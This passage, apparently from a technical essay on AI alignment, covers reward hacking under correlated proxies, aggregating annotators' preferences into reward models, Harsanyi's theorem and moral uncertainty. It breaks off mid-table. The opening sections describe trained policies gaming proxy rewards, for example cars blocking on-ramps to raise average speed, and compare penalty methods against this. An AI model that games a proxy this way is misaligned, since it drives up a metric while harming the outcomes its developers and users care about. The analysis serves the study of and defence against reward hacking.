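*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its main assumption on how people choose proxies. A traffic engineer might reward automated cars for the average speed on a road, because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when ordinary people are driving. The paper therefore assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $r$ across the states and actions that some base policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. In the paper's traffic simulation, cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway kept moving while the cars queued behind them stayed stuck.

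Let $G$ be a new policy's gain in the proxy over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. Let $\chi^2$ measure how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. It is the average, over what the base policy does, of the squared relative change in how often each state and action occurs. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in the true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

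$$\frac{1}{r}\left( G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2} \right),$$

provided that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the lowest gain over all reward functions with that correlation:

$$r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

Correlation is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so the true reward splits into a part of length $r$ along the proxy and a part of length $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ at right angles to it. The first part gains $rG$. The policy's movement has length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and a component $G$ along the proxy. In the worst case, the rest of the movement points directly opposite the second part.

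For positive $G$, both bounds are positive exactly when $G/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This is Karwowski and colleagues' condition again, with $r$ in place of $\cos\theta$ and distances weighted by how often the base policy visits each state and action.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the condition is easy to work out. Suppose the chatbot draws responses from its base model and keeps only those whose proxy score is in the top share $q$. Each surviving response becomes $1/q$ times as likely, so $\chi^2 = 1/q - 1$. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, the guarantee needs these correlations:

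| Responses kept | Proxy gain $G$ | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 9.9 | 0.96 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 31.6 | 0.994 |

To be safe in the worst case, mild selection needs only a mediocre proxy, but strong selection needs a nearly perfect one. If the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal, the true gain would be $rG$ at any level of selection, so stronger selection on even a weak proxy would keep increasing the true reward.

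Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method that subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward. The table gives the true reward this method achieved, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
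| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Training with the penalty improved on the base policy every time. In traffic and insulin dosing, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. These figures use the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

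Chatbot developers usually penalise changes in the choice of action instead. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, this kind of penalty either failed to prevent hacking or left no real improvement. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time chooses almost the same actions but leads to very different blood glucose levels. When every conversation is a single response, the two approaches are equivalent.

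Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to maximise the lowest reward that any function in the set assigns. Every function in the set has the same average under the base policy, so this also maximises the smallest gain over that policy. Without a shared average, maximising the lowest reward can conflict with unanimity, as it did for some reward-model ensembles. In five environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. However, the agent can't do anything the base policy never does, because an admissible reward function could rate such behaviour arbitrarily badly.

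The three approaches give different results for the warden. Visitors and income are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Maximising visitors shows a Goodhart drop, since income falls from 1.44 to 1. It is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the true reward to end below the base policy's, because the base policy here, the even split, has an income of 0. The unanimity rule makes the same comparison, with the base policy as the default. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues', and uses it to prove that a proxy corrected with human feedback is not hackable.

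### One reward for many annotators

So far we have assumed that there is one true reward and that we are uncertain what it is. Developers of language models also face disagreement, because their annotators want different things. The usual method fits a single reward function to all the annotators' choices using the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential model of choice from the last section.

The fitted reward respects unanimous preferences if every response can have its own independent score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the model then ranks responses by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, so A scores higher.

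Real reward models must score responses that were not in their training data, so they calculate scores from shared features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that unanimity can then fail for linear rewards under a wide class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

Here is an invented case. Two-thirds of annotators care only about accuracy and one-third only about warmth. They see two kinds of comparison:

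- One response is more accurate by 1 and less warm by 2.
- One response is more accurate by 2 and less warm by 3.

In both kinds, two-thirds prefer the more accurate response. According to the model, a 2:1 split means a reward difference of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the weights on accuracy and warmth are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the best fit solves

$$w_1 - 2w_2 = 0.69, \qquad 2w_1 - 3w_2 = 0.69,$$

which gives $w_1 = w_2 = -0.69$. The fitted reward penalises both accuracy and warmth, although no annotator dislikes either.

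The data could also include a third kind of comparison, in which one response is better by 0.1 on both features and everyone prefers it. With one such comparison for every ten of each other kind, the best weights are about −0.21 and −0.39, so the response everyone prefers still gets a reward 0.06 lower than the other.

Training can magnify this small gap. The standard method multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. With $\beta = 50$, the response that everyone prefers becomes about 20 times less likely, relative to the other, than it was in the base model.

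The fit goes wrong because the two disputed kinds of comparison point in directions only 7 degrees apart. They account for most of the loss, and the parameters that fit them best give strange results in other directions. The unanimous comparison involves a small difference in features, so getting it wrong adds little to the loss. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe the general problem in the same way, noting that one set of parameters has to fit every comparison and that a unanimous one may lie in a direction that hardly affects the total loss.

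Unanimity can fail even with a more flexible reward model. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree $k$ uses $k(k+1) + 2$ responses, so the dataset grows from four responses for a linear reward to 112 for degree ten.

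Thousands of annotators rarely all agree, but Hollender and Kraiczy also consider a setting with far fewer. Some developers train models on a short list of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each principle can be treated as an annotator. With three principles, one response should often be better than another on all three, and a reward model that reversed such a comparison would prefer the response that was worse on every principle.

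### Training that requires agreement

The simplest fix is to require the learned reward to agree with every unanimous comparison. This is always possible when the annotators' reward functions are linear, since each annotator's own reward function meets the requirement. Ge and colleagues point out that a linear program can find a suitable reward, and they also designed a voting rule that guarantees unanimity. Rules based only on which response the majority prefers can't guarantee it.

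In the example, constraints cost very little accuracy on the disputed comparisons:

| Fit to the disputed comparisons | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.637 |
| The unanimous response never ranks lower | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.640 |
| Neither weight is negative | 0.42 | 0 | 0.642 |

The second fit isn't safe, because it satisfies only the comparison it was given. A response that is better by 0.1 on accuracy and 0.3 on warmth would still score lower, although everyone would prefer it. The third fit never reverses a unanimous preference, even in comparisons it wasn't given, and its loss is less than 1% higher than the unconstrained fit's. However, it requires knowing what each group of annotators values, and it ignores warmth.

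Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. They prove that under suitable assumptions a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those absent from the training data, if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and have equal lengths. For the Bradley–Terry loss, a short calculation shows why. Let $z$ be the reward difference in a comparison, and let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to the annotator's choice. The loss is

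$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-yz}\right) = \ln\left(2\cosh\tfrac{z}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,yz.$$

The first term doesn't depend on anyone's choice. When the comparisons are evenly spread, its average is the same whichever way the reward vector points, so only the second term affects the direction. By symmetry, each annotator's choices pull the reward towards that annotator's own vector. The best fit therefore points along the average of the annotators' vectors, scaled to length 1. In the example, the weights would be in the ratio 2:1, matching the group sizes.

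Real comparisons are far from evenly spread because they come from what language models tend to write. Developers could choose or reweight comparisons to spread them more evenly, but Hollender and Kraiczy's result covers only the ideal case. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that even with ideal data, the fitted reward can contradict a consistent ranking that a majority supports on every pair.

A third option is to train only on pairs that all the annotators rank the same way. If these pairs cover every direction on which the annotators agree, any linear reward that fits them all must be a mixture of the annotators' rewards with no negative weights. But this discards a lot of data. If comparisons are evenly spread and the groups' vectors are at right angles to each other, half the comparisons remain with two groups, and one in 512 with ten. The method also loses information about group sizes,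 because unanimous choices look the same whether a group has two-thirds of the annotators or one-third. In the example, training this way on evenly spread comparisons would give accuracy and warmth equal weight.

These repairs ensure that the reward rises whenever everyone gains, but none of them makes the trained model follow the unanimity rule. The rule requires that everyone gains, or at least nobody loses, whenever the model acts on a higher reward. If accuracy and warmth are weighted 2:1, a response that is more accurate by 1 and less warm by 1 gets a higher reward, although a third of the annotators think it is worse.

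To follow the rule, a developer has to keep the rewards separate. During training, they can combine the rewards' gradients into a step that lowers no reward, as in multi-objective optimisation. After training, they can also sample responses from the base model until one scores at least as high as the default under every reward function and higher under at least one.

The less the listed rewards agree, the further the filter moves the chatbot from its ordinary behaviour. Suppose five rewards have jointly normal scores and the default is an average response. As with the random proposals earlier, one response in six passes if the correlations are one half, and one in 32 if the scores are unrelated. A filter that passes one response in six makes each of those responses six times as likely, which gives a $\chi^2$ of 5, while one that passes one in 32 gives 31. When $\chi^2$ is larger, a reward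 missing from the list has to correlate more closely with the listed ones before Laidlaw and colleagues' bound offers it any protection.

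## Harsanyi's theorem and what a complete ranking adds

A reward model fitted to many annotators combines their separate rankings into a single complete one. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi proved what form such a ranking must take if it respects unanimous preferences. His theorem was about the members of a society, but the mathematics is the same if candidate value functions replace them.

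### From agreement to weights

Suppose that each candidate ranks gambles by expected value, and that an overall ranking also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness. Suppose too that whenever every candidate ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the overall ranking. Then the overall ranking orders gambles by the expected value of

$$w = \lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_N v_N + c,$$

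where no weight $\lambda_i$ is negative. We already know that a positive mixture of the candidates never contradicts a unanimous preference. Harsanyi's theorem is the converse: a complete ranking that satisfies the axioms and never contradicts one must be such a mixture.

With finitely many outcomes, the proof is short. Each value function is a list of numbers, one per outcome. The weighted sums of the candidates with nonnegative weights, plus any constant, form a closed convex cone. If $w$ were outside this cone, a flat boundary through the origin would separate them, much as in Gordan's alternative, so some list $x$ would satisfy $x \cdot v_i \ge 0$ for every candidate and $x \cdot w < 0$. The entries of $x$ must add up to zero because the cone contains every constant function, positive or negative, so $x$ describes a shift of probability between outcomes. Adding a small positive multiple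 of $x$ to the gamble that makes all outcomes equally likely gives a new gamble. Every candidate ranks it at least as high as the original, but $w$ ranks it lower, which contradicts the assumption.

The signs of the weights depend on how much unanimity the overall ranking has to respect:

| What the overall ranking must respect | Weights |
|---|---|
| If two gambles are level for every candidate, they are level overall | Some may be negative |
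| If one gamble is at least as good for every candidate, it is at least as good overall | None is negative |
| In addition, if it is better for at least one candidate, it is better overall | All can be positive |

The last row is dominance. If a candidate's weight could only be zero, some shift of probability would be better according to that candidate, worse according to no other, and neutral in the overall ranking. Dominance rules this out, so each candidate has a positive weight in some version of the sum. Averaging these versions gives a single version in which all the weights are positive.

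### Two candidates and three options

Take the visitors and wildlife candidates from the marsh, and compare the default with the long raised path and the visitor centre. The path scores +4 for visitors and +2 for wildlife, and the centre scores +9 and −1. If visitors get a share $p$ of the weight, the path has an overall value of $2 + 2p$ and the centre $10p - 1$. Apart from ties, every weighting gives one of these rankings:

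| Weight on visitors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Path | Default | Centre |
| 10% to 37.5% | Path | Centre | Default |
| Above 37.5% | Centre | Path | Default |

The three rankings agree only that the path is better than the default, which is also the only comparison on which the two candidates agree. For any list of candidates, a preference shared by all positive weightings is a case of dominance, because if one candidate ranks an option lower, a weighting that puts nearly all the weight on that candidate does too.

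A complete ranking therefore requires the trustees to choose a row of the table, and the theorem doesn't determine which one. The ranking that equal weights produce depends on each candidate's arbitrary units, so equal weights aren't a neutral choice. In the units above, equal weights put the centre first. If the trustees multiply all the wildlife numbers by ten, equal weights put the path first and the centre below the default.

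Danan describes the weights in Harsanyi's theorem as almost arbitrary unless the scales are fixed. He also describes a stronger version, which Philippe Mongin proved in 1994. It covers every possible list of value functions and requires the ranking of two options to depend only on the numbers assigned to them. The weights must then be the same for every list, and they must be equal if the candidates are interchangeable. But this version takes the numbers as given, so somebody has already chosen the units.

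### Testing the premises

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to requiring the overall ranking to satisfy independence. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. Giving it to one seems as good as giving it to the other, but tossing a coin seems better because it is fairer. Independence doesn't allow the coin toss to be better, because it implies that a mixture of two equally good options is as good as each of them.

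People who value equality may also reject the unanimity condition. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets 10 units of well-being and which gets nothing. Each person's expected well-being is 5, so both prefer the toss to each getting 4 for sure, but the toss always leaves one person far worse off than the other.

Both objections matter when the candidates represent people, such as annotators or patients, but much less when they are rival hypotheses about value. A hypothesis has no claim to a turn, and nobody is badly off merely because an outcome scores well under one hypothesis and poorly under another. The case for respecting unanimity is also simpler for hypotheses, because if one of them is right and all of them rank $a$ above $b$, then $a$ is better. As with ensembles of reward models, this fails if every candidate shares an error. The usual case for equal weights is weaker,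 though, because people may deserve equal consideration but hypotheses can differ in how likely they are to be true.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise a different objection, that Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of well-being. Suppose an outcome can give a person 0, 36 or 100 units of well-being, and a gamble is better for a person when its expected square root of well-being is higher. The sum in Harsanyi's theorem is then a sum of the square roots, which are 0, 6 and 10. With equal weights, 36 units for each of two people is better than 100 for one and 0 for the other, because the square roots add up to 12 rather than 10. A utilitarian who adds up well-being itself would choose the unequal outcome, which has a total of 100 units rather than 72.

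Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't pick out one numerical scale. People could say which outcomes were better for someone, but there was no settled fact about whether one improvement was twice as large as another. If so, using the scale that represents rankings of gambles was a reasonable way to make utilitarianism precise, and Harsanyi had no other "true" scale to confuse it with. She accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because ranking gambles for each person separately doesn't show how to compare one person's gains with another's.

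Her defence doesn't tell an agent how to weight hypotheses. A weight of 90% on visitors and 10% on wildlife could mean that the agent is 90% confident in the visitors candidate and measures both on the same scale. It could also mean that the agent finds the two equally likely but thinks nine times as much is at stake for each unit of the visitors candidate. Both agents would make the same choices. The theorem shows that a consistent agent acts as if it had weights, but not that these weights measure anything. (Whether the stakes of different moral theories can be compared is a separate debate.)

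Completeness is the premise that forces an agent to choose weights. An agent that drops completeness can keep the other axioms and follow the unanimity ranking instead.

### Candidates that leave gaps

The candidates may also be incomplete. A trustee might have no view about whether a reed bed is better than a pond. In that case each candidate is a set of value functions, and small changes to the wording of a unanimity condition can matter.

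In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden warns against replacing "at least as good for everyone" with "not worse for anyone". To see why, suppose one trustee cares only about the north half of the marsh and another only about the south half. Each prefers a large reed bed to a small one and a large pond to a small one, but neither can compare any reed bed with any pond.

| Option | North half | South half |
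|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large reed bed | Small pond |
| 2 | Small reed bed | Large reed bed |
| 3 | Large pond | Small reed bed |
| 4 | Small pond | Large pond |

Option 1 is better than option 2 for the first trustee and not worse for the second, who can't compare them. In the same way, option 2 beats option 3, option 3 beats option 4, and option 4 beats option 1. If a change only had to be "not worse" for the second trustee, the trustees could keep switching options and end up back where they started. The unanimity rule avoids this as long as each candidate is a single value function, because "not below the default" then means "at least as good as the default". A trustee who can't compare some options should therefore be represented in the admissible set by several complete value functions.

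A complete overall ranking is harder to achieve when individuals' own rankings are incomplete. Danan proves that if a complete overall ranking satisfies independence, respects unanimous indifference and compares two options using only the values assigned to those options, it must treat every pair as equally good. Suppose each person's value functions put the gain from choosing $a$ over $b$ somewhere between −1 and 2. If we widen every range to run from −2 to 2, the gains from $a$ over $b$ have the same range as those from $b$ over $a$, so a complete ranking has to treat the two as equally good. The other conditions imply that a judgement based on the wider ranges also holds for narrower ones, so the ranking must treat $a$ and $b$ as equally good under the original ranges too. The same argument works for any pair.

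One response is to give up completeness and require agreement across a set of weightings. This gives the unanimity ranking if the set contains every weighting, and Harsanyi's sum if it contains only one. The trustees could agree, for example, that visitors should get between 20% and 60% of the weight in the original units. The centre would then rank above the default, but the trustees still couldn't compare the centre with the path. Another response is to give up independence and judge each option by its lowest value across the weightings. This rule compares every pair, but its ranking of two options can change when both are mixed with the same third option.

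In 2015, Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon published a theorem describing the overall rankings that respect unanimity when everyone's preferences may have gaps. As Kurata and Nakamura (2026) summarise it in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, every value function in the overall set must be a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set. But the overall set can leave out functions that everyone takes seriously. Suppose two trustees both keep the visitors function, the wildlife function and all mixtures of them, so neither can say whether the visitor centre is better than the default. The trust could still adopt the visitors function alone and build the centre without contradicting any unanimous preference.

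Kurata and Nakamura add a condition that prevents this. If nobody ranks one option at least as high as another, the overall ranking must not do so either. They assume there is some pair of outcomes that every function ranks in the same strict order. Their condition then holds exactly when, for each way of picking one function from every person's set, the overall set contains a weighted sum of those picks. If both trustees' picks are the wildlife function, the trust has to keep that function too, so it can't rank the centre above the default. If everyone has the same set, the two conditions together require the overall set to match it.

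Other candidates might violate continuity. For instance, one could value money only as a tie-breaker between options equal in love and fame, so that no amount of money makes up for a small loss of love. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem that requires only independence and allows infinitely many people. Their value functions assign each option a point in a space that may be only partly ordered, instead of a single number. If the overall ranking respects unanimous indifference, its value function is still a linear combination of the individual ones. With finitely many people and stronger unanimity conditions, it is a sum. Under one condition they discuss, if one person can't compare two options and everyone else ranks them equally, the options are also incomparable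 in the overall ranking.

### Unanimity that almost holds

Real rankings may occasionally contradict unanimous preferences. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the contradictions are small, the overall value is still close to a weighted sum of the candidates. Suppose that whenever every candidate ranks $a$ at least as high as $b$, the overall value of $a$ is at least the overall value of $b$ minus $\varepsilon$. Then some weighted sum of the candidates, with no negative weights, differs from the overall value by at most $\varepsilon/2$ for every option.

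An agent that maximises the overall value therefore gets within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible weighted sum, because at worst the overall value is $\varepsilon/2$ too high for the option it chooses and $\varepsilon/2$ too low for the best one. This limit holds however hard the agent searches, provided that these error bounds apply to every option it could find.

That proviso is hard to meet. In the last section's example, the fitted reward ranked a response below another that was worse by 0.1 on both accuracy and warmth. The gap in reward was only 0.06, but it grows to 6 if the agent can find a response that is better by 10 on both features. The theorem also guarantees nothing once $\varepsilon$ is as large as the range of overall values, because a constant function, which puts zero weight on every candidate, is then close enough.

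### Agreement for opposite reasons

So far all the candidates have used the same probabilities. If they also differ about the facts, they can agree on an action for incompatible reasons. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997.

His main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of the poorer country want it. One group expects it to sweep away their old way of life and looks forward to that. The other group expects only a little more convenience and would hate to lose their traditions. With invented figures for the value of the bridge relative to no bridge:

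| Group | Chance of transformation | Value if transformed | Value if not | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | 80% | +5 | +1 | +4.2 |
| Traditionalists | 10% | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |

Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this gives the organisation no reason to build it. In his view, a preference by itself isn't a reason, so an observer has to look at people's reasons for their preferences, and here those reasons conflict. He concludes only that the agreement doesn't settle whether to build the bridge, not that building it would be wrong.

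If the modernisers are right about the facts, the bridge the traditionalists asked for gives them an expected loss of 3.8. A unanimity rule misses this possibility if it has only two candidates, each combining one group's beliefs with that group's values. The agent can avoid the problem by treating beliefs and values as separate uncertainties. Two sets of probabilities and two value functions make four candidates, and the rule then rejects the bridge because combining the modernisers' beliefs with the traditionalists' values gives an expected loss. But if the agent knows that the right beliefs and the right values come from the same group, two candidates are enough, because one of them has both right and the bridge has an expected gain under each.

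### Why one planner can't adopt everyone's beliefs

When beliefs differ, a complete overall ranking can no longer respect every unanimous preference and still give weight to everyone. Suppose two trustees put the chance of rain at 70% and 40%, and a planner uses the average, 55%. A wager gives the first trustee a gain of 1 if it rains and a loss of 1.5 if it doesn't, and the second trustee is indifferent to it. The first trustee expects a gain of 0.25, so by dominance the planner should favour the wager. But at 55%, the first trustee's expected gain is −0.125, so the planner ranks the wager below the default.

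The planner can avoid all such conflicts over the first trustee's wagers only by adopting that trustee's probabilities. The same is true of the second trustee, and since the planner can't adopt both sets of probabilities, one trustee must have a weight of zero. This argument assumes that for each person there are outcomes that matter only to that person. Mongin proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. If the overall ranking only has to follow strict preferences that everybody shares, it must take its probabilities or its values from a single person, and if it has to respect dominance, no such ranking exists.

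Sets of probabilities help only if different people's sets overlap. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes a 2016 result for people who follow Bewley's theory. The planner's set of probabilities must lie inside the set of each person who has a positive weight. If one person puts the chance of rain between 30% and 50% and another between 40% and 70%, the planner has to stay between 40% and 50%. If the second person's range starts at 55%, the planner must ignore one of them. People who follow Bewley's theory also start betting with each other when their sets don't overlap.

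Nakamura then allows degrees of plausibility. Each person gives every probability distribution a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible ones and higher for the rest. A gamble counts as at least as good as another if, under every distribution, it does worse by no more than that distribution's penalty. Nakamura proves that even with this flexibility, the planner can include everyone only if some distribution is among the most plausible for all of them. If one person's single most plausible chance of rain is 45% and another's is 46%, the planner has to exclude one of them, even if both consider nearby figures almost as plausible.

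In these impossibility results, the planner has a single value function and can therefore compare any two certain outcomes. The unanimity ranking instead pairs each set of beliefs with its own value function and leaves two options unranked when the pairs disagree about them. This lets it respect the same preferences without excluding anyone. But it still accepts spurious agreements unless the agent adds the missing combinations of beliefs and values.

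### Limiting which agreements count

Another response is to ignore some unanimous preferences. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, require the planner to respect unanimity only when the choice depends on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the planner's values and probabilities can then both be weighted combinations of everyone's. The planner who put the chance of rain at 55% would no longer have to approve the first trustee's wager, because the trustees disagree about rain.

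In *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance* (2014), Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler propose a different test. Everyone must prefer the action, and there must also be a single set of probabilities, which nobody has to believe, under which everyone would prefer it.

Two gentlemen about to fight a duel fail this test. Suppose each values winning at +1 and losing at −5, compared with walking away, and each believes he has a 90% chance of winning. Each expects to gain 0.4, so both want to fight. But a duellist gains on average only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and they can't both have a chance that high, so at least one of them would do better to walk away, whatever the true odds are.

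The bridge passes the same test, because if the chance of transformation were 10%, the modernisers would expect to gain 1.4 and the traditionalists 0.4. The test excludes agreements that can't benefit everyone under any shared view of the facts, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits under the correct view. A stricter test, the unanimity rule with all the combinations included, requires each person to gain under every person's probabilities. The bridge fails this test.

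Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting condition can also be too strict for agents that don't rely on a single set of probabilities. Suppose one person will receive £100 if it rains and another £100 if it doesn't. Both think the chance of rain could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and both judge their prospects by the lowest expected amount, which is £30. If they agree to share the money equally, each gets £50 for certain. Yet no single probability of rain makes both of them better off on average, because one person's expected gain is always the other's expected loss. The condition would therefore reject the agreement, even though sharing the money removes all their risk.

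A probability that everyone agrees on can still be misleading. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own, and put it back. An observer asks both how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each knows the number is even only if the other person also drew white, so both answer 10%, and any weighted average of their answers is also 10%. But the observer can infer from such low answers that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

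*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that this kind of private information is also a problem for the rule that counts only choices based on identical beliefs, because the planner may have to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would reverse if they pooled what they knew. An agent whose candidates learned from different data could make the same mistake, so it should update each candidate's beliefs on all the data before checking whether the candidates agree.

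## Moral uncertainty and options better on every theory

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right can face the same problem as the trustees of the marsh, who had several views about what to value. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all these facts but doesn't know what she ought to do, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

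Each theory that Alice takes seriously ranks her options by choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. A theory that ranks everything can serve as a candidate value function. Most philosophers who write about moral uncertainty have looked for a way to weigh the theories against each other. Dominance is attractive because it seems to need no weighing.

### The missing exchange rate

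The default proposal from MacAskill and his co-authors is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The agent multiplies an option's value under each theory by her credence in that theory (her degree of belief, between 0 and 1), adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. This makes sense only if each theory measures how much better one option is than another and the theories share a unit, whereas dominance requires only each theory's ranking of the options.

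Moral theories don't have a shared unit. Suppose an agent is equally confident in utilitarianism and in a Kantian theory that forbids killing an innocent person as a means. She can push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill $n$ people. If the theories can be weighed, there should be some threshold for $n$ above which she ought to push him. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) uses 27.38 as an example to show how odd this is. It is hard to see what could make that number right and 6 or 12 wrong.

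Closely related theories have the same problem. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, mentions total and average utilitarianism. In a population of eight billion, giving one person eight more units of well-being raises the total by eight and the average by a billionth. If a unit of one is worth a unit of the other, average utilitarianism counts for almost nothing, and any other rate seems arbitrary. (Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help, since it leaves the weights open.)

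Tarsney argues in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that some theories can be compared. Suppose Clara is certain that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is too. If she considers only two theories, and they agree completely about pleasure, she can use a unit of pleasure to put both theories on a common scale. If she has 40% credence in the theory that includes beauty, she can count beauty at 40% of the value it has under that theory. But this requires pleasure to be equally valuable under both theories, which isn't guaranteed if one treats value as an objective feature of the world and the other treats it as a product of human attitudes.

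Gustafsson doubts that even a universal scale of moral value would be enough. There could then be two versions of utilitarianism, identical except that every value in one is twice as large. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't support one version over the other, so the agent would have to divide her credence between them arbitrarily.

### Rules that avoid the comparison

Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that in any choice, the gap between the best and worst options should count as equal for every theory. Tarsney reports Andrew Sepielli's objection that this changes the exchange rate between theories from one choice to the next, and can therefore require a course of action that is worse than another on every theory.

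Here is an invented example. An agent has equal credence in two theories and faces two separate choices, whose values add up:

| Choice | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | Accept | +3 | −1 |
| Monday | Sabotage | −9 | 0 |
| Tuesday | Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | Accept | −1 | +3 |
| Tuesday | Sabotage | 0 | −9 |

On Monday, the gap between the best and worst options is 12 on Theory 1 and 1 on Theory 2. Accepting gains 3 on Theory 1, a quarter of the gap, and loses 1 on Theory 2, the whole gap, so under the rule she declines. On Tuesday the theories swap roles and she declines again. She ends with 0 on both theories, though accepting twice would have given her +2 on both. Sabotage, which she was never going to choose, widened the larger gap each day and so made the gain from accepting a smaller share of it.

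My Favourite Theory is a simpler rule, under which the agent follows whichever theory she finds most credible. Gustafsson had defended it with a co-author in 2014, but later found that it has a similar fault. Suppose an agent gives two theories 50% credence each, and a new paper is about to raise one of them to 60%. She doesn't know which. After reading the paper, she will face this choice:

| Option | Theory the paper supports | Other theory |
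|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up whichever theory the paper supports. If Theory 1 is true, the chance that the paper supports it is 60% by Bayes' theorem, so always going up has an expected value of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$, while always going down has a value of 4. The calculation for Theory 2 is the same. Before she reads the paper, the plan that My Favourite Theory requires is therefore worse on both theories than always going down.

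The stakes in this example depend on what the paper says, which may seem strange. Gustafsson gives a longer example without this feature. He also shows that several other rules fail in the same way, including doing whatever is most likely to be right, scoring options by their rank under each theory, and a version of Lockhart's rule.

Gustafsson suspects that every rule without comparisons between theories will fail one of his tests. Without them, we can say only that two theories disagree about the choice after the paper and that one is slightly more credible. He thinks it is hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow the more credible theory. This step doesn't apply to the unanimity rule, which keeps the agent at the default when the theories disagree, however credible each is. He points out that weighing the theories with a fixed exchange rate always passes his tests,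 even if the rate is arbitrary, so it might still be the best approach.

### A cycle from three theories

If the problem with these rules is that they can select an option that is worse on every theory, we could start by requiring agents to avoid such options. In 2013, William MacAskill examined a principle called Dominance over Theories. Under this principle, you should choose $x$ over $y$ if at least one theory in which you have credence gives you reason to do so and none gives you reason to choose $y$ over $x$.

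This goes wrong when theories leave gaps. MacAskill's simpler case has three options, O, P and Q, and three theories, each of which compares only two of the options. To make it concrete, suppose a donor can fund a concert hall (O), a school (P) or a nature reserve (Q):

| Theory | Its one comparison | Incomparable with both |
|---|---|---|
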